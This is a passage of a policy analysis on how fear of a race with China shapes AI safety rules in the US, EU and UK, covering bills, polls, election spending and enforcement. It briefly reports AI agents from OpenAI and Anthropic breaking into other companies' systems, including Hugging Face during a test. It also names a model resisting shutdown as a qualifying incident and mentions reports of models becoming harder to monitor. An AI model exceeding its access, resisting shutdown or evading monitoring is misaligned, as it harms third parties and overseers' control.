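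After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, though the company could go to a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that had just reached the revenue threshold could owe a full year's revenue after 25 days.

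The qualifying incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, a model resisting a lawful shutdown, and a model pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The draft excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the company could argue that the law would not have covered the incident that made the law urgent. The government could reply that the test ended, for legal purposes, when the agents reached someone else's computers. Lawmakers would need to settle this in the text.

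The race argument is fairly weak against this bill. A company would not need permission before releasing a model, and a shutdown order would affect only the company that had lost control. The main risk to the American lead is that the draft sets no time limit on an order. A long shutdown of a model that engineers use for research could slow the development of its successor. A federal order could not switch off copies of a Chinese open-weight model that people had already downloaded, which limits what the law could achieve but doesn't make an American kill switch slower or more expensive.

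Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill in 2026. The official House record lists the text introduced on 23 July. The bill and the FRONTIER Act will each lapse unless Congress passes them before early January 2027.

### The dialogue with China

Meanwhile, Trump's government was opening talks with China, the rival it cited as a reason not to slow down. On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communication about AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost the same, except that the Chinese one keeps the term "AI". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due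 by November.

Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he wanted them to share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other of serious incidents. Afterwards he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding.

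That result is modest because it concerns how armies use AI, not how fast companies develop it, and because neither country can easily check what happens inside the other's command centres. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. An oral promise would be hard to keep if one side believed that keeping a human involved would make it lose a battle.

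The dialogue barely weakens the premise that China would not hold back, because Beijing has not agreed to slow development, test frontier models for loss of control or match any American law. But it does weaken the claim that coordination with China cannot even be discussed, because it gives both governments a place to propose matching duties. An incident channel could also stop one of them from mistaking an accident for an attack.

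In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, competitors can become more reckless when they know more about each other's capabilities. If that holds for governments, sharing methods for testing models would be safer than sharing the results.

### China or the president

Trump's own position was a bigger obstacle than China in this case, but the two explanations overlap because he defended his position with the race argument. His speech in Shenzhen on 19 November against international regulation suggests that he would reject even rules that bound both countries. VOA quotes him as calling the technology "almost completely good" and promising to reject rules that would destroy its potential. He could hold those views even if China had no AI companies. But he may also believe that China would cheat on joint rules, in which case the race argument would still be part of his reasoning.

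The companies' behaviour also suggests that Trump had concerns beyond keeping them ahead. Their leaders had told the White House that they wanted to slow down and had accepted outside audits, but he still offered them only a voluntary accord. If keeping them ahead had been his only concern, their willingness to accept limits should have carried more weight with him.

Congress had not forced him to choose, because it had sent him neither bill. Both bills were less than five months old when the Shenzhen summit ended, so ordinary legislative delay explains part of the result.

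Pressure for stronger action continued after the summit. On 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay saying he found it "hard to imagine" that humanity could control a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Wang had once told Congress that the fastest country to adopt AI in warfare would win. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared the essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, saying "it can’t wait until 2027". The race argument would be much stronger against a unilateral pause like this than it is against the Accord's audits or Lieu's kill switch.

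## What voters say when safety rules are set against the lead over China

Trump's refusal to slow down for fear of China conflicts with what voters tell pollsters. When asked to choose between AI rules and the American lead, more people pick the rules, although most Americans also want their country to lead.

### Polls that pose the trade-off

Scott Rasmussen surveyed 1,000 registered voters online for Napolitan News Service (2026) on 9 and 10 March 2026. He asked whether it was riskier to leave AI companies with little regulation or to impose strict rules that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader" in AI. Of those surveyed, 43% said limited regulation was riskier, 33% said strict regulation was, and 23% were not sure. The 10-point gap between the first two groups is too wide to be sampling error. According to Napolitan News Service, 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats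 called limited regulation the bigger risk.

If anything, Rasmussen's wording favoured the race argument, because he named a harm that strict rules might cause but none from weak rules. Still, someone who did not believe that regulation would help China could choose the rules without giving anything up, so some of the 43% may still value the lead.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling company Change Research conducted from 3 to 7 April. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that might mean ceding the lead in AI to China. Republicans were more likely than other voters to oppose regulation, but more of them wanted it than opposed it. In February the company had asked 1,741 voters how AI would affect their own lives, without mentioning a trade-off. Seventy percent expected a noticeable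 change within five years, and more expected it to be negative (43%) than positive (25%).

Voters held these preferences before the incidents of summer 2026. In a Change Research survey of 2,299 voters in March 2025, majorities in both parties preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive globally. In late June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that advocates more cautious AI development, polled 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to get extremely powerful AI first.

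The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations, commissioned a poll that offers weaker evidence. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported in March that AI guardrails and copyright protection had more support than the view that America's lead over China in technology is important. But people can agree with all of those statements, so the lower support for leadership does not mean that anyone would give up the lead to get a safety law.

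Other surveys, which didn't mention China, found strong support for regulation. In a September 2025 Gallup survey cited by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), 80% of adults wanted the government to keep safety and data-security rules for AI even if that slowed development. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 65% of adults, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Support was much lower in Rasmussen's poll, perhaps because he mentioned China, called the regulation "strict", or asked about risks.

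### What a forced choice can measure

A forced choice makes people say whether safety or leadership should take priority, which they don't reveal by rating both as very important. But Rasmussen did not say how much the strict regulations in his question would reduce the lead. A voter could sensibly accept a duty to publish safety plans but oppose a halt to development.

Sponsors can also raise support for their preferred answer by describing it attractively. The AI Policy Institute described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. In the same poll, it asked whether the United States should use its advantage to stop every country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and "aggressive testing requirements". This was a different and much more ambitious policy, and only 50% agreed, 25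 points below support for the careful approach. Another 23% preferred to build such AI as fast as possible to outpace China. Neither question was specifically about a rule that binds only American companies.

Rasmussen and the AI Policy Institute asked very different questions, and both found more support for caution than for speed, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the percentages. The share of voters who would accept a particular law, if they knew how much it would reduce the lead over China, could be well above or below 43%.

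### How much Americans want to lead

RAND, a research organization, surveyed 2,000 Americans in spring 2025 and found much more enthusiasm for the race. In *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37% rated the importance of American leadership in AI a 10 on a scale of 0 to 10, and 72% rated it at least a 6. Concern about Chinese leadership was almost identical, at 38% and 72%. RAND concluded that the public agrees with the White House that winning should be a top national priority.

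Americans sound less committed in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June. In the survey, 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Only 22% chose "extremely important" (Pew Research Center, 2026, detailed results).

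The RAND and Rasmussen surveys are closer than their headlines suggest. If a rating of 6 or 7 means roughly "somewhat important", then about three quarters of Americans in each survey think U.S. leadership matters at least that much. RAND didn't ask what people would give up for it, so its results are compatible with Rasmussen's. In Change Research's March 2025 survey, a majority supported stricter rules, and a majority also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's development of AI.

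Older people and Republicans place more importance on leadership. In the Pew survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over called it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30, as did 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently, according to Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026). A Republican voter may therefore support a domestic safety law but reject the international agreement that would remove the race argument against it.

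Most Americans also do not share politicians' view that the United States leads the AI race. Pew found that 36% think China is more advanced in developing AI, 12% think the United States is, 18% think they are about equal and 33% are not sure. Government testers estimate that the best Chinese models are months behind the best American ones. A warning that regulation will lose America its lead may not persuade people who think China is already ahead, though it could make them more anxious to catch up.

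### Whether race messages change minds

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested arms-race messages in an experiment. They told all their respondents that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The researchers randomly assigned other people to read one of three short news articles:

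- A nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- An article on the risks warned that the arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- A "common humanity" article gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

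Everyone then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if the United States had to give up some advantages. On average people weakly agreed with both, and their views on one were almost unrelated to their views on the other (a correlation of −0.05).

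Neither the nationalist article nor the one quoting Hawking changed these views much. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, and its readers were also more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. People may therefore want both safety and a lead over China until someone explains why they might have to choose.

This experiment is weak evidence about public opinion on safety laws. Zhang and Dafoe asked about military spending and cooperation, years before ChatGPT made AI familiar. Their control group had also just read about an arms race, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a further message to that story.

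In a survey from 2024 or earlier, America's New Majority Project, a political polling group, asked voters whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limited development. It asked again after they had considered the threat of Chinese leadership. Support for speed rose by 14 points to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. The survey had no control group, and people who hear the same question twice may guess which answer the pollster expects. Even so, the result suggests that the race argument can persuade a minority of voters, but not enough to make speed the more popular choice.

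### What the industry's money bought

In August 2025 technology investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It raised $125 million from donors including Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the group defended the growth of AI as critical to countering China.

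Its first advertisements appeared that December. Leading the Future (2025) said it wanted members of Congress who "don't play ideological games with America's economic and national security future". One advertisement supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, for "promoting American technology investment" in the race to beat China. Gold (2025) noted in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the advertisement did not mention AI. The group may have judged that beating China would appeal to Republican primary voters more than the AI industry would.

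Another advertisement attacked Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. His defeat is poor evidence that voters disliked his safety law or worried about China, because the field was crowded and his supporters outspent Leading the Future. Public First, a rival network that favours stricter regulation, spent $15 million to help him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Anthropic, which also has a commercial interest in AI policy, gave half of the donations to Public First's committee, Public First Action.

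Leading the Future also lost support because of the primary. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million. Both networks then largely stayed out of the close races in the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

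| Network | Spending | Candidates for Congress backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

The table uses NDTV Profit's figures from the days after the election, before officials had called every race. Leading the Future had a high success rate, but many of its candidates had safe seats. Most of those in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The losers included Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. The winners Public First supported included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53.

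Campaign spending did not guarantee a politician's support either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, and he then publicly supported state AI regulation.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats had at least 259 House seats, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The party also took six governorships from Republicans.

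Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Three quarters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. NDTV Profit reports that two thirds of voters in the poll thought AI would do society more harm than good.

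But voters can call many things a major factor, and about nine in ten said this of government corruption and of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). Trump's approval was 38%, and most voters thought his military action against Iran had been wrong. In a separate report, CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". In an October poll cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because Republicans had also turned against data centres.

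There is better evidence that opposition to data centres helped Democrats. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. The survey cannot rule out that some people turned against data centres because Trump praised them.

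Voters' reasons for opposing data centres had little to do with frontier safety or China. In the same survey, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry. The election was therefore not a vote on audits or incident reports. Voters nevertheless approved nearly all of the 41 local measures on data centres, most of which restricted construction. Computing power is one of America's main advantages over China, so widespread construction bans could threaten the lead more than a duty to publish a safety plan would. Fear of losing the race did not stop voters from restricting construction, though developers can still build elsewhere.

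### Officials, donors and voters

The race argument has more influence on officials than on voters. Trump weakened a voluntary review of new models partly because he feared losing America's edge, while more voters in Rasmussen's poll worried about too little regulation. The gap is even wider on preemption, which Republican leaders repeatedly used the race argument to support. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that only 16% of voters in a 2026 poll, including 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. The poll's sponsor supports regulation, but 16% is so low that the poll's wording is unlikely to explain the whole result.

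It is harder to tell how far the argument persuades donors. Andreessen has made it for years, but investors in AI companies would have a financial reason to oppose regulation even if China had no AI industry, so their spending shows only that they want lighter rules.

Officials can ignore voters on this subject as long as few people choose a candidate because of it. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's money. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Forty-one senators who accept the race argument could therefore block any bills the new Congress takes up, even if most voters reject that argument.

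## The European Union: which duties were delayed and which were kept

Europe does not lead in AI, so opponents of AI rules there warn of falling further behind the United States and China, which they often name together. At a Paris trade show in June 2023, French President Emmanuel Macron said the worst case would be for Europe to invest much less than both countries, fail to create leading companies and "decide to start with regulation", Kramer Levin reports. His economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, warned at the same event that "we will regulate technologies that will not be ours", according to Tech Monitor.

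The EU AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever they are based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American or Chinese company that sells in Europe therefore has the same duties as a French one, and a rule that slowed the American leaders might help Europe catch up. But a European developer usually sells most at home, so it cannot avoid the rules by launching elsewhere first. It also tends to be smaller, which makes fixed costs harder to bear.

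### The attempt to spare foundation models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament also wanted binding rules for foundation models, which the final Act calls general-purpose AI models.

Germany, France and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, objected late in the negotiations. In November 2023 they circulated an informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They wanted European companies to "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI", but did not name China or the United States. They mainly argued that the risks of AI come from its applications rather than from the technology itself.

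Germany, France and Italy opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and a second tier of duties for some of them. They proposed that each developer publish a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, and called this "mandatory self-regulation". There would be no penalties at first, and authorities could introduce them only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the breaches. Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, said Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide" (Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023)).

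The paper threw the talks into disarray, according to Meyer (2023) in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*. Sayeedi (2023) wrote in *Last minute national objections to the EU's AI Act are a mistake* that members of the European Parliament walked out. Agence Europe called the governments' position a U-turn and thought a compromise based on each system's potential impact was becoming less likely.

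Negotiators nevertheless reached a deal on 8 December, after almost 40 hours of talks. The Act that followed has binding duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable. Three days after the deal, Macron complained that "we are very far from the Chinese and the Americans" and said Europe would have to look at the rules again if it lost leading companies because of them (Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023)).

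The race argument had powerful backers in this case, but they still failed to remove the duties, probably because the Parliament had to approve the law. The argument was also hard to separate from the interests of one company, the French AI start-up Mistral. DataEthics credits Mistral with leading Macron to oppose parts of the draft, and GZERO Media describes his campaign as an unsuccessful attempt to help firms like Mistral. The three governments got part of what they wanted, since they had proposed codes of conduct and a code later became the main way for companies to show that they comply.

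### What the Act requires of the most capable models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The Commission's examples of systemic risk include chemical and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Fortune (2026). Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft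 and attack. These duties also apply to models released under an open licence, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

This is more than California's SB 53 requires, because a company cannot satisfy the European law just by writing a weak safety plan and following it. But the Act does not make a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model, so any delay depends mostly on how long the developer's own tests and repairs take.

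Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to explain what compliance looks like, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for those whose models pose systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply and show in some other way that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

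### Draghi, the companies and Washington

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report the Commission had requested. He blamed Europe's weak technology sector for much of its productivity gap with the United States, and noted that American developers had built about 70% of foundation models since 2017. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and criticized the AI Act's compute threshold as a precautionary rule that would apply to leading models.

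Draghi's report is poor evidence about the effects of the AI Act. The Act had entered into force only a month before the report came out, and none of its provisions applied until February 2025. Any costs he could measure came from older laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. He also blamed much of the gap on other causes, including a divided European market and too little funding for growing companies.

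In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. They wrote that complicated and overlapping rules endangered European champions and the ability of other industries to use AI at the scale global competition required. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect in August as planned.

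Draghi's own request that September was narrower. He asked for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.

The American government also pressed for weaker rules. Vance had attacked European regulation in Paris that February, and in April the US mission to the EU objected to the draft Code of Practice. In August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. US officials objected mostly to duties on large American firms, so their pressure gave Brussels little reason to delay rules for European makers of lifts and medical devices.

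### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in May 2026. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
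| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

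The companies had asked for two years. They got 16 months for high-risk uses, 12 months for products, and no pause for general-purpose models. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates do not depend on whether technical standards are ready, so businesses should not count on another extension.

The delay will also have effects after 2027, because a company that puts a high-risk system on sale before the new date can generally keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A hiring program launched in late 2027 could avoid duties that would have applied under the old timetable.

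The amendments loosened other rules. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must still take measures to support such knowledge. AI in machinery moved largely into separate product law. But the Omnibus also created the new ban, which carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. It also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. When a company builds an application on its own model, the Office can now inspect the company's premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income.

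The Omnibus did not change the articles on systemic risk or on fines for model providers. It made one small direct change in this area, removing the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act. The Commission must still judge whether the code is adequate, and companies can still rely on it.

In the introduction to the regulation, the European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Without them, companies would have had to meet high-risk requirements with no agreed way to show that they had done so. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives the same explanation in its account of the May deal. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) provides independent support, reporting that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for supervision.

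The legislators mentioned competitiveness and innovation, but not China or the United States. Late standards would have been a reason for delay even if Europe had no rivals. They do not fully explain the delay, because the EU could have hurried the standards or let the duties apply before the standards were ready. Years of warnings about falling behind probably made delay more attractive.

Europe kept its rules for frontier developers, the kind of rules that American opponents mainly use the race argument against. The European version of the argument also includes the worry that ordinary industry will adopt AI too slowly, which the delay for high-risk systems addresses. Keeping the frontier duties puts a fairly small burden on Europe because most of the companies they apply to are American. The Omnibus therefore fits the European fear of falling behind better than American pressure, but administrative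 lateness is enough to explain most of it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from model providers, evaluate their models, order them to correct problems and have a model withdrawn. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% would be €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a violation.

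The powers took effect days after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. But a Commission official told reporters that both companies had informed it "bilaterally before they become public", according to Euronext. By either account, the Commission depended on the companies to disclose the break-ins. It also had to negotiate for access to advanced models during 2026, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic was harder to deal with than OpenAI.

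The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

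One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Mondaq, the other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training material and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests, which matters for the race argument because a purely American law would be hard to apply to them.

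According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or removed a model from the market. An open letter that Uuk summarizes urged European leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, market removals and fines where necessary. The signers also wanted the EU to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, since the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves. Four months is a short time for an investigation, but until the Commission challenges a company that resists, nobody can tell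 how much the duties constrain frontier developers.

The EU now uses the race as an argument for AI rules, warning that fierce competition is pushing companies to release powerful models without enough testing. It hopes the Democrats' victory in Congress will make a global agreement easier, though Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects an agreement to take time.

### Whether regulation explains Europe's lag

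*The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), by Anu Bradford, makes the fullest case against blaming regulation for Europe's weakness in technology. Bradford, a legal scholar whom Abiri cites on that weakness, blames capital markets, bankruptcy law, immigration policy and Europe's divided market.

A start-up in Texas can sell across the United States in one language and under broadly similar laws, while a start-up in Portugal faces new languages, consumer habits and national rules at each border. A European company that needs a very large investment often has to seek it in America. Bankruptcy law can punish failed founders for years, which discourages both founders and investors. Talented foreigners founded or helped to build many of the leading American technology firms.

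The order of events supports her. Google, Amazon and Facebook became dominant long before the GDPR applied in 2018. In 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft, Macron and Le Maire were already complaining that Europe had fallen behind in AI, so the Act cannot have caused that lag.

Frontier AI makes some of these conditions worse, because training a leading model takes enormous amounts of money and computing power. Egypt Independent puts Europe's share of the world's computing power at only 3% to 5%, and Macron said Europe must do much better on financing. Repealing the duty to report incidents would not give Europe more computing power.

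The best reply to Bradford is that regulation can do real damage without being the main cause of the lag. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and her co-authors, found that the GDPR drove about a third of available apps from Google's store and that the launch of new apps fell by half. Such damage hurts most where money is already scarce, so Europe's weak capital markets may be a reason for lighter rules. Regulation can also add to the fragmentation that Bradford blames, when national authorities apply the same EU law differently.

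This reply is more convincing for the high-risk rules than for the duties on frontier models. Thousands of small firms may build hiring or medical software, and a fixed cost could keep some of them out, much as the GDPR did with apps. Very few companies train models above 10^25 operations, and audits and reports are a small expense for them. Mistral is the only European company among the five Code of Practice signatories named above, so removing the systemic-risk duties would mostly help the American companies that Europe is trying to catch.

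## The United Kingdom and South Korea: a bill postponed and a law passed

In 2024 the British government promised to regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models, but by the start of December 2026 it had not published a bill. South Korea's National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2024, and the law took effect 13 months later. Both countries are close American allies that want a bigger AI industry, and neither has a realistic chance of overtaking the United States and China. Fear of falling behind should have affected them similarly, so something else must help to explain why only South Korea has a law.

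### How Britain's bill kept slipping

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, committed ministers only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*.

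Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would "shortly launch a consultation" on the proposals. More than a year later he had not done so, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told a committee that the government had described the planned scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected a bill too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. Computer Weekly lists a draft bill expected at the end of 2024 and a consultation expected in late autumn 2025, neither of which had arrived by March 2026.

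Ministers then stopped giving dates. When asked for a timetable in January 2026, Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, said the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In July, a minister in the House of Lords answered a question about AI legislation by pointing to a "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

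The summer's break-ins by AI agents changed the government's tone. In August Narayan told Reuters that Britain could introduce binding rules if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. But he announced no frontier AI bill in his statement to Parliament on 7 September. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, listed £115 million for biosecurity and for responding to AI incidents, new security guidance, and a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for services such as hospitals and power companies. He wrote that existing security practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He meant this as reassurance, but it also supports making such precautions a legal duty, since the developers knew about them and did not take enough of them.

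### The reasons for the delay

Ministers have never announced abandoning the bill, so the reasons given for the delay come mostly from reporters and outside observers. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. In June 2025 it reported that Kyle wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

The copyright dispute, over whether AI companies may train models on protected work without permission, was already holding up another bill, the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the dispute dominated the bill's last stage, when the two Houses of Parliament repeatedly sent the text back to each other. A short AI bill about a handful of developers could have avoided that dispute, but a broader one would have delayed frontier safety rules until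 musicians, publishers and technology companies reached a settlement.

Growth was another reason. The government wants Britain to be Europe's leading destination for AI investment, and Narayan told Parliament that Britain should not be a country that "watches the next technological revolution happen elsewhere". He was warning against falling behind, but he did not name China as the country that would get ahead.

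### Fear of China and fear of Washington

A British rule would do little to help China overtake the United States. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google is American, and most of the other companies a frontier law would cover are in California. If complying with British rules took too long, these companies could launch later in Britain while continuing to develop and sell their models elsewhere. Britain would lose early access to the products and perhaps some investment.

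When British officials talk about China, they mostly treat it as a security threat. The National Cyber Security Centre warned in November that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, and considered China probably the best-equipped country to carry one out, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). That is a reason to protect hospitals and power stations, but not a reason to exempt American developers from safety duties.

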